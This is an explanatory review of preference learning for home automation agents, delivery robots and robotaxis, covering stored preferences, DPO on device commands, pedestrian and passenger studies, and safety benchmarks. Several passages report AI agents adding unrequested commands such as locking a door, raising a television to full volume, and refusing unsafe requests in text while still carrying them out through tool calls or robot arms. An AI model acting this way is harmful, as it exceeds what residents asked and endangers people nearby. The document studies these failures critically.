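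Starting with an empty memory, IoTGPT produced all the required commands for at best 83.5% of 97 test requests. Depending on the language model, 8% to 22% of requests led to extra commands. For example, when told "If there's no one at home, save energy", the agent also locked the door. Yu and colleagues suggest that some users would want this, which may be true, but it would lock out someone who was in the garden without a key.

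### What IoTGPT remembers

IoTGPT keeps a *task memory* of past requests, their subtasks and the values chosen in each context, such as sleeping or exercising. It updates this memory when the resident corrects a proposal.

IoTGPT stores preferences in a separate table as levels of six properties: temperature, brightness, humidity, noise, air quality and security. If the air-conditioner history shows that a resident likes a cool room for sleeping, the table records "temperature: low" for that context. In a home that has only a fan, the agent can then raise the fan speed instead. IoTGPT puts these entries in the model's prompt rather than fine-tuning the model on them, so its results are not evidence about DPO or RLHF.

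Fifteen people aged 24 to 32 compared IoTGPT with two earlier language-model agents, SAGE and Sasha. Each agent handled eight requests in one set of nine devices, then in another set in which a fan, a smart window and a camera took the place of devices such as the air conditioner and door lock. Participants rated how well the settings matched the preferences, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Agent | First set of devices | Changed set |
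|---|---|---|
| Sasha | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| SAGE | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| IoTGPT | 6.0 | 5.6 |

IoTGPT's score fell only slightly when the devices changed, which supports storing properties instead of device settings. But the preferences came from 100 records of device use generated by GPT-4o, not from the participants. IoTGPT condensed these records into its tables, and the researchers explained those tables to the participants. The other agents received the raw records, so participants judged all three agents against a summary that only IoTGPT had been given. The study is good evidence that IoTGPT can follow a table of preferences, but weak evidence that it can learn what a resident wants.

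The same participants then set up three automations of increasing difficulty, including one that prepares a bedroom for sleep. IoTGPT was about 70% faster with a full memory than with an empty one. Participants used IoTGPT for only about an hour, so none of them tried the bedroom automation overnight.

### Storing a preference or training it into the weights

Adding a stored preference takes almost no effort, but training one into the weights requires labelled pairs and a training run, and personal preferences would need separate weights for each household. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for enhanced personalised user experience in Smart Homes*, Rey-Jouanchicot, Bottaro and colleagues (2024) reject fine-tuning because every change of preference would require another round. In their 11 written scenarios, adding preferences to the prompt raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average grade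 by up to 52%. The researchers wrote the preferences themselves, partly to suit the scenarios, so the gain in a real home could be smaller.

Stored preferences are also easier to reverse than trained ones. A resident with flu who wants 22 °C for a week can change one entry and change it back afterwards. With trained weights, she would need new preference pairs that favour 22 °C, or an older copy of the model that lacks everything it has learned since. However, the model has to find the right stored entry and follow it, and a very short entry may be too vague. For example, the assistant in *AdaHome* (2026) reduces "I want to relax" to "relax", which doesn't specify the light or temperature.

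Neither storing preferences in a table nor training a model on them guarantees privacy. IoTGPT keeps its memory on its own server but uses a cloud model, and one participant worried about private information in spoken requests. A preference table is also an easily readable record of when someone sleeps. *Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes HomeLLaMA, which keeps a small model and the resident's profile at home and sends a disguised version of a request to a cloud model only if the resident approves. Trained weights are harder to read than a table, but a company that trains one model on many families' records can't simply delete one family's data from it.

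HomeLLaMA also suggests a sensible way to separate general skills from personal preferences. It fine-tunes the model to link requests with relevant devices, which is useful in any home, and stores the preferences separately.

### DPO on household commands

Very little published work covers preference training for these agents. The clearest case comes from Xiaomi, whose app suggests device operations such as closing the bedroom curtains. In *DevPiolt*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to make these suggestions, first with supervised training and then with DPO, using about 9,000 interactions from two weeks of user data.

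The preferred action in each pair is what the user did. Two rules supply the rejected action:

- The user has never done it within an hour of that time of day.
- It reverses something the user did on the same device in the last ten minutes, or two minutes for devices that people switch often, such as lights.

These rules capture timing without anyone comparing two suggestions. If a resident has just turned off an indoor camera, the second rule trains the model not to suggest turning it back on. But the first rule treats anything new as unwanted. If a resident is home with flu for the first time, heating at 2 p.m. could become a rejected action because she is usually at work then.

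DPO only slightly increased the share of suggestions that exactly matched the user's action, from 43.57% to 44.33% of 4,882 test cases, or about 37 more cases. Supervised fine-tuning had added more than 10 percentage points. This measure may not capture all of the benefit, since DPO was meant to prevent annoying suggestions. In a sample of 50 suggestions that users disliked, bad timing was the least common cause, but there was no comparable sample from before DPO.

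Xiaomi's live service reached 255,000 users a day, and acceptance of its suggestions rose by 29.1%. That result is for the whole system, which also hides suggestions when the model's confidence is low, and this would raise the acceptance rate even without DPO. The app carries out a suggestion only after the user accepts it, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the model acted on its own.

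No comparable test seems to exist for buildings or industrial equipment. *Helios* (2025) describes a language model for the energy sector whose reward model learned from ranked answers to 5,000 questions, but the answers were text rather than commands. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) lists a trial in a real office with 30 workers that reported energy savings of 47.9% and a 26.4% gain in comfort, but that system used prompting and occupant feedback.

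### Rewards for correct commands

Other developers use reinforcement learning with rewards for correct commands instead of preferences. *MiCU* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model for Xiaomi's home app, trained in this way after several supervised stages. In a one-week live test, users corrected 2.59% of its actions, compared with 4.16% for the older rule-based system.

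Residents, like robot operators, probably leave many mistakes uncorrected, so a low correction rate doesn't mean that everyone else was satisfied. Experts who checked a sample of complex requests judged 21.7% of the new model's actions wrong, though this figure can't be compared directly with the correction rate because the sample was harder than ordinary traffic.

Delayed effects are even harder to capture. *HomeFlow* (2026) describes an agent whose reward depends on whether a simulated home reaches the requested state. The episode ends once all the conditions are met, so a bedroom that reaches 19 °C at 10 p.m. counts as a success even if it is too cold at 3 a.m. A real resident might then turn up the heating, but a log would link that override to the 3 a.m. setting. To use the override correctly in training, the trainer would have to trace it back to the rule created the evening before.

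### What an override should teach

Suppose an agent sets a bedroom to 21 °C every night, and the resident lowers it to 19 °C on 18 nights out of 20. The agent can store "19 °C for sleeping" in memory and use it the next evening. With DPO, the result also depends on the starting model, as it did for yielding. If the two unchanged nights count as preferences for 21 °C, and the reference model chose 21 °C four times as often as 19 °C, ideal training with $\beta = 1$ raises the odds of 19 °C from 1:4 to 9:4, or about 69%. With either method, a mistake causes some discomfort and the resident can correct it.

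Suppose the kitchen smoke alarm sounds 12 times in a year while she is frying food, and she silences it every time. This record is even more consistent than the heating record, but every alarm was false, so neither DPO nor a memory could use it to learn when silencing the alarm would be dangerous. A table like IoTGPT's could make the problem worse if it applied a preference for low noise, learned from the television, to the alarm. The homes in the IoTGPT study had no smoke alarm, so this remains untested.

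The front door lock's records have a similar problem. If the resident unlocks the door at 4 p.m. each day for her daughter, they show the time but not who was outside.

A reasonable division would let the agent learn about comfort within limits that it can't change:

| Device | What overrides can teach | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | Temperature for each activity and time | Stay between 17 and 24 °C |
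| Television | Usual volume | Maximum volume |
| Front door | When to suggest locking it | Unlock only when an identified resident asks; always allow exit from inside |
| Indoor camera | When to offer to turn it off | Turn on only with the consent of everyone in the room |
| Smoke alarm | Nothing | Give the agent no command that silences it |

These limits belong in the software that carries out the commands. That software can block a command every time, whereas the constrained objectives discussed earlier limit only average harm. Rey-Jouanchicot and colleagues tell the model that rules matter more than preferences, but a model may not follow its prompt. They also filter the list of available actions before the model chooses, which is safer if the software rejects any action not on the list. However, the algorithm printed in their paper allows the agent to switch off any controllable device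 that is on, so the agent could silence a smoke alarm if the home treated its siren as one of these devices.

The limits must also reflect what people can tolerate. One participant in the IoTGPT study complained that an agent, apparently SAGE, had suddenly raised the television volume to 100. HomeFlow blocks settings beyond a device's physical range, but 100 is probably within the television's range. Yu and colleagues propose a lower cap, such as 50, because the user's review is the only protection against unsafe commands in their prototype.

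Some decisions are better left to the resident each time. In *SHACR* (2026), a language model proposes repairs when two home automations conflict, but the software applies them only if the user approves. Asking about every decision would be tiresome, and timing matters too. In simulations reported in *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025), residents accepted suggestions more often during or after their main activities.

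### When two occupants disagree

Suppose Marta likes the shared living room at 18 °C and her father likes it at 23 °C. Both temperatures are within the fixed limits, so the limits don't determine which one the agent should choose. If Marta lowers the heating 30 times in a month and her father raises it 10 times, a model trained on the overrides would learn that 18 °C is preferred 75% of the time. But the number of overrides doesn't measure how uncomfortable each person is. Her father may adjust the heating less often because he doesn't have the app.

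This could easily happen in practice. *OccuReward* (2026) notes that building simulations already model thermostat overrides differently for average and tolerant occupants. Tolerant occupants would presumably leave fewer overrides to learn from. The paper also cites differences of 1 to 1.5 °C between the temperatures that men and women prefer.

Storing each person's preferences doesn't resolve conflicts between them. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that an agent serving several people needs an explicit rule for settling disagreements, because otherwise it may favour whoever words a request most assertively. An agent may also fail to notice a disagreement. In *MAP*, Lee, Choi and Mutlu (2025) gave a single GPT-4 agent 60 rules describing three people's schedules and preferences, with 12 conflicts among them, and tested it on meeting rooms, a care robot and home heating.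 The agent retrieved only about half the rules, and in the worst scenario it identified and resolved about 30% of the conflicts. A system that divided the work among several agents did much better.

In the heating scenario, housemates settle conflicts by discussion, so the agent is most useful when it notices a conflict and tells them. Lee and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people, which reinforced the need for users to check the proposed solutions. However, the participants planned for imaginary people and didn't have to live with the results.

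Besides separating learned preferences from fixed limits, Marta and her father therefore need to agree on how to share the heating. They might choose 18 °C in her bedroom and 23 °C in his, and take turns choosing the living room temperature in the evenings. The agent can still learn what each of them likes, but it shouldn't give Marta more evenings because she overrides it more often.

A fixed limit can also settle a conflict in one person's favour. If Marta's father is ill and they agree on a minimum of 20 °C whenever he is in the room, she can no longer have 18 °C there while he is present, however often she overrides the heating. The limit is meant to do this, but someone in the household has to agree to it and be able to change it when he recovers.

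Delayed rules need the same agreement. IoTGPT prompts the person who made the request for a review, which works well for someone living alone. If Marta sets an overnight heating rule at dinner, the agent should also show it to her father before he goes to bed.

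## Studies of the people whose preferences are collected

Marta and her father can talk about the heating, but a pedestrian meets a delivery robot for only a few seconds, can't see its settings, and usually has no say in its training. Developers tend to collect preferences from whoever is easiest to reach. FlowPilot learned from its robots' operators, Waymo's ratings came from trained raters, and Xiaomi's app learned from its own users.

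Leaving pedestrians out of the preference data matters only if they would label the same behaviour differently from passengers, owners or paid annotators. Most studies that compare these groups measure what people say or do around a vehicle, without involving a language model or preference training. Their results give some idea of how each group would label behaviour.

### The same stop, from the seat and from the kerb

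The most direct comparison comes from a real crosswalk in Spain, where Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023) had 32 people both ride in an automated car and cross in front of it. In the four main tests, the car approached at 30 km/h and always stopped, but participants didn't know it would. It started braking either 40 or 20 metres before its stopping point. The researchers call the later braking "aggressive", but it was well short of an emergency stop. In two of the tests, a light strip on the bumper turned from red to green as the car slowed, and a screen showed the passenger that the car had detected a pedestrian.

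Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. The published counts give these averages:

| Braking | Pedestrian's confidence that the car would yield | Passenger's confidence in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle, no signals | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Late, no signals | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Gentle, with signals | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Late, with signals | 5.3 | 5.5 |

Participants had more confidence in gentle braking both as passengers and as pedestrians, so the two roles would produce similar labels on this question. Their judgments of the braking itself differed by role. Without signals, 24 of the 32 participants called the late braking aggressive to some degree as passengers. As pedestrians, only 11 did, and the other 21 called it adequate. Gentle braking seemed too conservative to 12 participants as passengers and 18 as pedestrians.

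The passenger feels the deceleration and objects to it, while the pedestrian sees the car stop in time.

The wording of the question could also reverse a pedestrian's label. Most labels would probably favour gentle braking if a trainer asked which stop gave the pedestrian more confidence, but late braking would do better, by 21 people to 14, if the trainer asked which braking was adequate. The pedestrians' actions support asking about confidence, because they stepped into the car's lane at a greater distance from the car when it braked gently than when it braked late.

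Pedestrians' answers and actions also differed for the light strip. It raised their reported confidence under both kinds of braking, but they crossed earlier only when the car also braked gently. A trainer who relied on the questionnaire would overestimate the light's effect on crossing.

The participants were university staff, friends, relatives and others. The experiment compares different ways of yielding. Because the car always stops, the results can't show who would object if it drove on.

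### Who should give way

In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) asked more directly about giving way. Their online survey described a driverless golf cart in a shopping mall or airport. They assigned 57 people to imagine being pedestrians and 59 to imagine being passengers.

In one scene, the cart is behind a pedestrian who has other people on one side and traffic pylons on the other. Most people in the pedestrian role chose to step aside. Passengers mostly wanted the cart to stay behind until it had room to pass, so each group tended to accept the inconvenience itself.

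The pedestrians' choice to move out of the cart's way is a poor guide for training, because many said that having a cart behind them made them anxious or that it might hit them. A trainer who saw only the choice could conclude that people are happy to move, and reward the cart for driving up close behind them. Some passengers suggested a better rule, that the cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way.

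In another scene, which resembles the crossing, a pedestrian approaches the cart's path from the side. Participants judged stopping much safer than steering around the pedestrian at the same speed. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 1.8 points on a safety scale that normally runs from 1 to 5. Slowing down scored about 0.8 points higher than steering around. If the cart went first, people felt safer when it signalled its intention.

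Passengers of real robotaxis sometimes want the car to yield less. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 users in China, aged 19 to 29. One remembered a car that kept letting others go and stood still for more than 30 minutes. Another said that nobody in a hurry would choose a robotaxi. A third wanted selectable driving modes, including a faster one, and thought the car could sometimes bend traffic rules slightly as long as passengers were safe, but he didn't mention the safety of people outside the car. Other users considered robotaxis safer than human drivers because the cars drive cautiously and obey the law.

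Deng and He don't connect the cars' caution with preference training, but their interviews show what could happen if a company trained on passengers' ratings alone. One user also complained that the car, unlike a human driver, can't judge whether a pedestrian wants to cross. If that is why the car waits, training it on labels that favour "go" would make it drive on more often, including when the pedestrian does want to cross, without improving its judgement.

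### What the rater can see

A written description of either kind of braking in the Spanish experiment would be "the car stops for the pedestrian". A drawing from above would show the same line for both, because the car takes the same path to the same stopping point. A rater comparing written plans or drawn paths therefore couldn't express the preference that participants felt from the seat. The drawing would need to show speed, perhaps with a dot for every half second, and even then the rater would have to imagine the deceleration.

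Golchoubian and colleagues used overhead sketches because the pandemic prevented tests with a real cart. They acknowledge that the sketches convey little about the cart's speed, its size or the timing of an encounter, and that some participants may not have imagined themselves in the right role.

Moving images show timing, but there is only indirect evidence of how they change people's answers. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of crossing in front of automated vehicles. A virtual reality study of 20 people in Leeds found no significant link between trust in the vehicles and the decision to cross. In an online survey with videos, 589 people in China were more willing to cross if they trusted the vehicles more. The viewing method or the country might explain the difference, but sample size alone could also explain it. A simple correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be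 statistically significant with 20 people, but only about 0.08 with 589.

Virtual reality lets researchers test behaviour that would be too dangerous on a street. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) notes that real-world studies cover a narrow range of vehicle behaviour because researchers keep speeds low for safety. Its 30 participants walked on a treadmill through a virtual street and could earn a bonus for crossing quickly while keeping their distance from the vehicles. The bonus gave them a reason to be careful around cars that couldn't hurt them. However, it also meant that the researchers decided how much distance a second of delay was worth, which is one of the things a preference study should learn from its participants.

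Even people who encounter a robot in person may not be able to judge it usefully. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, had ten people walk around a real robot and rate how comfortable they felt with it under three policies. People who had spent more than two seconds within 60 centimetres of the robot clearly preferred one policy. The others tended to give all three a middling score, apparently because they hadn't experienced enough to judge. For a pavement robot, the most informative rater would be the person it has just passed, and asking that person a short question on the spot might be more useful than having people rate many clips at a desk.

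### Disagreement between raters and between countries

The counts from the Spanish crosswalk also give a rough measure of agreement. Suppose a trainer sorts the answers about late braking without signals into conservative, adequate and aggressive. Two pedestrians picked at random would agree 53% of the time and two passengers 60%, but a pedestrian and a passenger would agree only 40% of the time. Labels pooled from both roles would look noisy, although part of the disagreement would come from a consistent difference between pedestrians and passengers. Recording each rater's role would let the trainer separate that difference from disagreement within each role.

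Agreement within one role may be low because raters are careless, the clip is unclear, or people want different things. Showing some pairs to the same rater twice helps distinguish these causes. A rater who contradicts their own earlier answer was probably guessing. If two raters each repeat their answers and still differ, they really disagree.

Some disagreements are between people from different countries. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) compared Spanish and Australian participants, who felt similarly safe when an automated vehicle braked moderately. During an emergency manoeuvre, the Australians felt safer than the Spanish, but their confidence fell dramatically in scenes where the vehicle hit other pedestrians. The Australians also reported being more influenced by people crossing nearby, except when those people took bold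 risks. Two groups of volunteers can differ in many ways besides nationality, so these results don't measure national character, but they are a reason to check labels in each country.

Preference labels can reverse between countries with different traffic rules. When Golchoubian and colleagues asked where the cart should drive in a corridor full of people walking the same way, the pedestrian group preferred the left, most often because faster vehicles overtake on the left on the road. The survey covered only the United States and Canada, and the researchers warn that its results may apply only where traffic keeps to the right. In Britain the same reasoning would put the cart on the right, so a robot trained on the North American labels would choose the side that people there least expect.

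### Twenty answers for every scene

Annotating at scale is demanding even when annotators don't have to compare two behaviours. For *Social-LLaVA* (2025), Payandeh, Song and colleagues chose about 2,000 scenes from recordings of robots in crowded public places and collected more than 40,000 human answers about them, or roughly 20 per scene. Annotators picked from fixed options for questions such as how dense the crowd was, how fast the robot was moving, how far away each person was, and which way each person was facing. For other questions, they wrote sentences about what the robot sees, where people will go next, what the robot should do, and why.

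The annotators worked from single images, so they couldn't see whether a woman near the robot's path was speeding up or slowing down. A sentence such as "she will continue across" was therefore partly a guess, and the chain of reasoning and the recommended action were based on that guess. Payandeh and colleagues accept that a scene may have several socially acceptable actions, or none that people agree on, and they leave this problem unsolved. They don't report how many annotators took part or how often the annotators agreed.

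Each question has one answer and no rejected alternative, so the answers aren't preference labels. To use them for DPO, a trainer would need to supply a worse answer to each question, as E-SocialNav did by changing facts in good answers.

Payandeh and colleagues used the dataset for supervised fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter VLM, also called Social-LLaVA. Fifteen people rated its responses to 50 questions. Its recommended actions averaged 4.19 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.77 for GPT-4V, both now old. Its advantage was much smaller on the exact-match test described earlier, where it beat GPT-4o by only two images. GPT-4o was a newer model, which may explain part of the difference, but the judges may also have rewarded well-explained answers.

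Some of the same researchers have since tried to do without such labels. Song, Le and colleagues (2026), in *HUMAIN*, describe language supervision as costly and instead train a small navigation model from recordings. During training, a larger model that also receives people's body poses guides the small one, which later works from camera images alone. This removes the cost of annotation, but the model is again learning by imitation, so the only judgement it can learn is that of whoever controlled the recorded robot.

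### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Comparisons also take time. In the navigation study by Wang and colleagues, ten raters, all students or professionals in robotics, made 1,500 comparisons for the main model. Each comparison showed two segments of about 15 seconds, so watching every segment once takes about 12.5 hours in total, or 75 minutes per rater. The researchers also drove the simulated robot through 500 demonstrations themselves.

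Finding suitable people and showing them realistic scenes is probably harder than paying them. Golchoubian and colleagues paid 2 dollars for a survey that took 24 minutes on average, or 5 dollars an hour. Even at four times that rate, 12.5 hours of raters' time would cost 250 dollars, so cost doesn't explain why robotics students judged the clips instead of a broader group of pedestrians.

*Active querying* saves raters' time by choosing pairs whose answers should teach the reward model the most. Wang and colleagues select pairs with high *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain the predicted answer is. If the reward model gives one behaviour a probability $p$ of winning, the entropy in bits is

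$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If the model predicts a 99% chance that raters prefer stopping to driving at a pedestrian, their answer would provide only 0.08 bits of information on average. The software instead shows them a choice between stopping and passing behind her when the model gives each option a 50% chance of being preferred, because that answer would provide a full bit.

But a 50% prediction can have two causes. The model may not have learned what people want, or people may not care which behaviour they get. To separate these, a trainer can keep several candidate reward models and calculate

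$$\text{information gained} = H(\bar{p}) - \text{average of } H(p_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the prediction of candidate $k$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction. Suppose one candidate gives stopping a 95% chance and another gives it 5%. The average is 50%, and the answer would provide about 0.71 bits towards deciding which candidate is right. If both candidates say 50%, the gain is zero, because either answer fits them equally well.

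Informative pairs can be hard for people to judge, because a prediction near 50% may only mean that the two crossings are nearly identical. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) proposes asking people to compare the two solutions for which a wrong choice would be worst. It reports that these questions are easier to answer and give more reliable feedback. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a trade-off in which asking fewer questions means spending more computing time on each one, and proposes choosing questions in batches. The questions in a batch need some variety, or the rater may be asked about nearly the same scene repeatedly.

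None of these methods measures danger directly. If the reward model is confident but wrong about a scene with a child behind a parked van, its entropy for that scene is low, so the software won't generate a question about it. A trainer should therefore reserve some questions for pedestrian scenes, however confident the model is.

Wang and colleagues trained small control networks, not a language model. In simulations with 15 moving people, the robot trained with the learned reward spent 4.8% of the time within 30 centimetres of someone. The best of three policies trained with a hand-written reward spent 25.1% of the time that close, and took longer to reach its goal. The comparison favours the learned reward somewhat, because the hand-written one penalised only distances below 20 centimetres. A version without the demonstrations and the initial exploration spent 6.1% of the time within 30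 centimetres, with the same number of comparisons. The study didn't test selected questions against random ones, so it doesn't show how much selecting them contributed.

### Asking for a sentence instead

A person can also state a preference directly. In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues let users tell a robot, for example, to keep clear of their path. A language model turns the request into a rule for that kind of room. A second step converts the rule into four weights between 0 and 1, for a short route, distance from objects, distance from people, and speed. A motion policy already trained to use such weights then controls the robot without retraining.

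Twenty-four people stated preferences for four still images each and then judged the resulting rules. They gave the better language model's rules an average of 6.35 out of 7 for interpretability, but never saw the robot act on their preferences. In separate trials in a home kitchen, a request to stay as far from people as possible increased the robot's average distance from 1.42 to 2.01 metres. It also cut the robot's speed from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second, which the user might not have wanted.

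A sentence can change all four weights at once, so it may carry far more information than a comparison. But the method collects preferences only from the robot's user, and in a supermarket the settings one customer chooses also affect the other shoppers.

In 2024, researchers at Rutgers University proposed a way to involve the other people on the road. People would control the pedestrians and other cars around a pretrained driving model in simulation, and the researchers would fine-tune the model using these people's physical and physiological responses, with help from language models. Unlike a recorded pedestrian, a person playing one could react to the car by hesitating, stepping back or walking on. The researchers left validation with data from testbeds in New Jersey and New York City as a future step, so the proposal isn't yet evidence that the idea works. Bodily responses would also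 need interpreting, since a faster heartbeat might mean that the person feared the car or had only hurried across.

### Combining the answers

Someone has to decide how to combine labels from different groups. Suppose that 80% of passengers want a car to drive on in a certain kind of scene and 95% of pedestrians want it to yield. If 70% of the raters are passengers and the rest are pedestrians, 42.5% of the labels favour yielding. If the reference model yields half the time, ideal training with $\beta = 1$ gives a car that also yields 42.5% of the time. With equal numbers of passengers and pedestrians, the same opinions give 57.5%, so the company's recruitment of raters affects how often the car yields.

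A majority vote makes this worse. If 70% of the raters are passengers, the option to drive on wins the vote on a typical pair, and the trainer keeps only the winning label. The data then doesn't record any disagreement, and training pushes the yielding rate towards zero.

Averaging ratings can protect a minority that feels strongly. Suppose 70% of raters are passengers, who give yielding 6 out of 10 and driving on 7, and 30% are pedestrians, who give them 9 and 1. Yielding wins with an average of 6.9 to 5.2, even though most raters prefer driving on. But people may use the scale differently, so one person's 6 may mean the same as another's 8, and a group that learns how the system works can change the result by giving extreme scores.

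With a minimum standard for bystanders, the trainer does not have to weigh saving a passenger a few seconds against a pedestrian's safety. The trainer first removes every behaviour that fails the standard, then uses passengers' preferences only to choose among the rest. Part of the standard can be physical, such as a minimum distance or time to collision, and enforced in the same way as the fixed limits on household devices. Pedestrians can provide another part.

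For that part, averages are again a poor guide. When the car at the Spanish crosswalk braked gently without signals, pedestrians rated their confidence that it would yield at 5.3 out of 7 on average, yet 5 of the 32 had little or very little confidence. When it braked gently and used its light strip, only one did. A standard that allowed at most one pedestrian in 20 to have so little confidence would accept only gentle braking with the light. A real standard would need ratings from far more than 32 people, including wheelchair users and others who cross slowly. It would also need to protect children, whom the survey participants worried about most and who can't easily act as raters.

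The standard should also apply only when someone may want to cross. Otherwise, it could cause more half-hour waits like the one the robotaxi user remembered. Under such a standard, passengers and pedestrians may disagree less than the argument over who goes first suggests. At the Spanish crosswalk, gentle braking made both groups more confident.

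## Tests of whether learned preferences carry over

A preference label records a judgement about one kind of behaviour, on one machine, in one setting. Developers usually want the trained policy to work more widely than that. They may train a model on written answers and then let it control a robot, train it in a simulator and send it onto the street, install it on a new machine, or take it to another city. Each of these moves can fail on its own, so each needs its own test:

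| Move | Result that would show the preferences carried over |
|---|---|
| Conversation to action | Training on text alone makes the robot's movements safer, as well as its answers |
| Simulation to the world | An improvement in simulation reappears on the real machine |
| One robot to another | An improvement on one robot reappears on a different one, with no labels from the new robot |
| One place to another | In a city with different yielding customs, the policy does about as well as one trained on local labels |

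Every test should also evaluate the model as it was before preference training. Otherwise, a good result in the new setting may only mean that the model could already do well there.

### From conversation to action

The cleanest comparison would be to ask a model whether an action is safe in a given scene, then have the same model control a robot in that scene. Most benchmarks include only one of these steps.

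The first version of ASIMOV, Google's set of safety questions for robots, tested models' judgement. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo answered questions based on hospital injury reports, and about 90% of their answers matched the desired ones. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google also used questions of this kind to train its reasoning model for robots, but tested the model's understanding of physical danger with additional scenes and written scenarios.

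*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested the plans agents made in response to orders in a simulated home. Some orders were dangerous, such as putting bread on the stove and turning the stove on. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of the plainly hazardous tasks. A better language model improved the agents' planning but barely changed their awareness of danger.

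The 90% and 10% figures come from different agents and different tasks, so comparing them can't show that models take actions they can identify as dangerous. Hazards are also easier to recognise when someone has just asked about them.

Both results are old as well. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, put six current general-purpose models in control of robot arms. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. Some instructions are dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone into a bowl of water. Others are harmless but have a dangerous obvious solution, such as moving a cup of milk when a power strip lies in the direct path. In a few tasks, a hand or a pet gets in the way after the robot has started. People judged the outcome of every run. These are the results without the safety layer that the researchers went on to add:

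| Model | Harmful runs in simulation (of 276) | Harmful runs on the physical arm (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | 10 |

The definition of harm is strict. Carrying milk over the power strip counts even if nothing spills, and so does picking up a phone that the robot should have refused to move. Harm caused by clumsy movement also counts, so the rates reflect both bad judgement and bad control. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 to unstable motion, and they kept Luna off the physical arm because it had moved unpredictably in early tests. The rates also include some tasks about misleading text in the scene, which the better models nearly always handled safely. Excluding those tasks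 would make most of these models look slightly worse.

The models did poorly on tasks where the instruction was harmless but carrying it out could be dangerous. For example, a delivery robot told to take a parcel to number 14 might meet a woman stepping off the kerb at the crossing. Training a chat model to refuse harmful requests gives it little practice at handling such dangers, because the request itself is harmless.

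RoboRisk still doesn't separate judgement from action, since its tasks don't include a matching question in words. A model that carries milk straight over a power strip might say this is safe if asked, which would show that it lacks the judgement, or it might say the milk should go around, which would show that it has the judgement but doesn't act on it. More preference training on text might correct the model's judgement but would probably do little to make the model act on it. Zhu and colleagues cite another study, *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), whose subtitle gives its conclusion that refusal does not survive robot control.

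For connected devices, the closest evidence comes from software agents. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) summarises a study, Mind the GAP, which found that agents that refuse a request in text do not reliably refuse it when making tool calls. A home agent's commands are tool calls, so an agent could correctly explain why it shouldn't unlock the door for a stranger and still send the unlock command during a longer task. Agents may also fail to apply personal preferences. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cites a finding that agents could recall simple facts about objects but struggled to use a person's routines when planning.

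Google's newest tests come closer to testing actions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain, but it gives no scores. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the new reasoning model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and resumes work only once the area is clear. This is a form of yielding, but the claim comes from the developer and doesn't show where the behaviour came from.

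Google DeepMind (2026) reports in the model card that the model complies with Google's content rules about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does, but made significant gains on tests of physical safety. If physical safety can improve while compliance in conversation stays level, there is reason to expect little from chat training alone, and a good record in conversation is at best a weak guide to how a model will control a robot.

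Preferences learned in conversation are harder to carry over to robots that must act quickly. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced the second version of ASIMOV, found a gap between models' performance on text and on video. It also found that small models and models with less time to compute typically did worse. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, describes the first gap as models understanding text better than they perform on video and action. Both gaps affect a robot at a crossing, because it needs a fast model that can track moving people.

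The benchmarks listed in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* also don't measure how long a robot takes to respond to danger from start to finish. The paper cites a trial in which coding agents controlling a real arm needed about 30 minutes for a task that takes a person 20 seconds. At that speed, a robot that judges correctly could still avoid putting a phone in water, but it would act far too late to protect a pedestrian.

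### From simulation to the world

The developers of DPO-AF, the method that trained a language model on machine-checked driving plans, make an explicit argument for moving from simulation to real roads. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, it has three premises:

1. The controller decides only from what the car sees, such as "pedestrian in front".
2. If an object detector performs about equally well in CARLA and in reality, the controller behaves the same way in both.
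3. If the second premise holds and the controller obeys the critical rules in simulation, it also obeys them in reality.

To support the second premise, the researchers ran a detector called Grounded SAM on images from the CARLA driving simulator and on real driving images. For cars, pedestrians and traffic lights, the detector's accuracy at each confidence level was similar on both sets of images. The researchers conclude that the controllers can be used directly in real driving systems with the same degree of formal guarantee.

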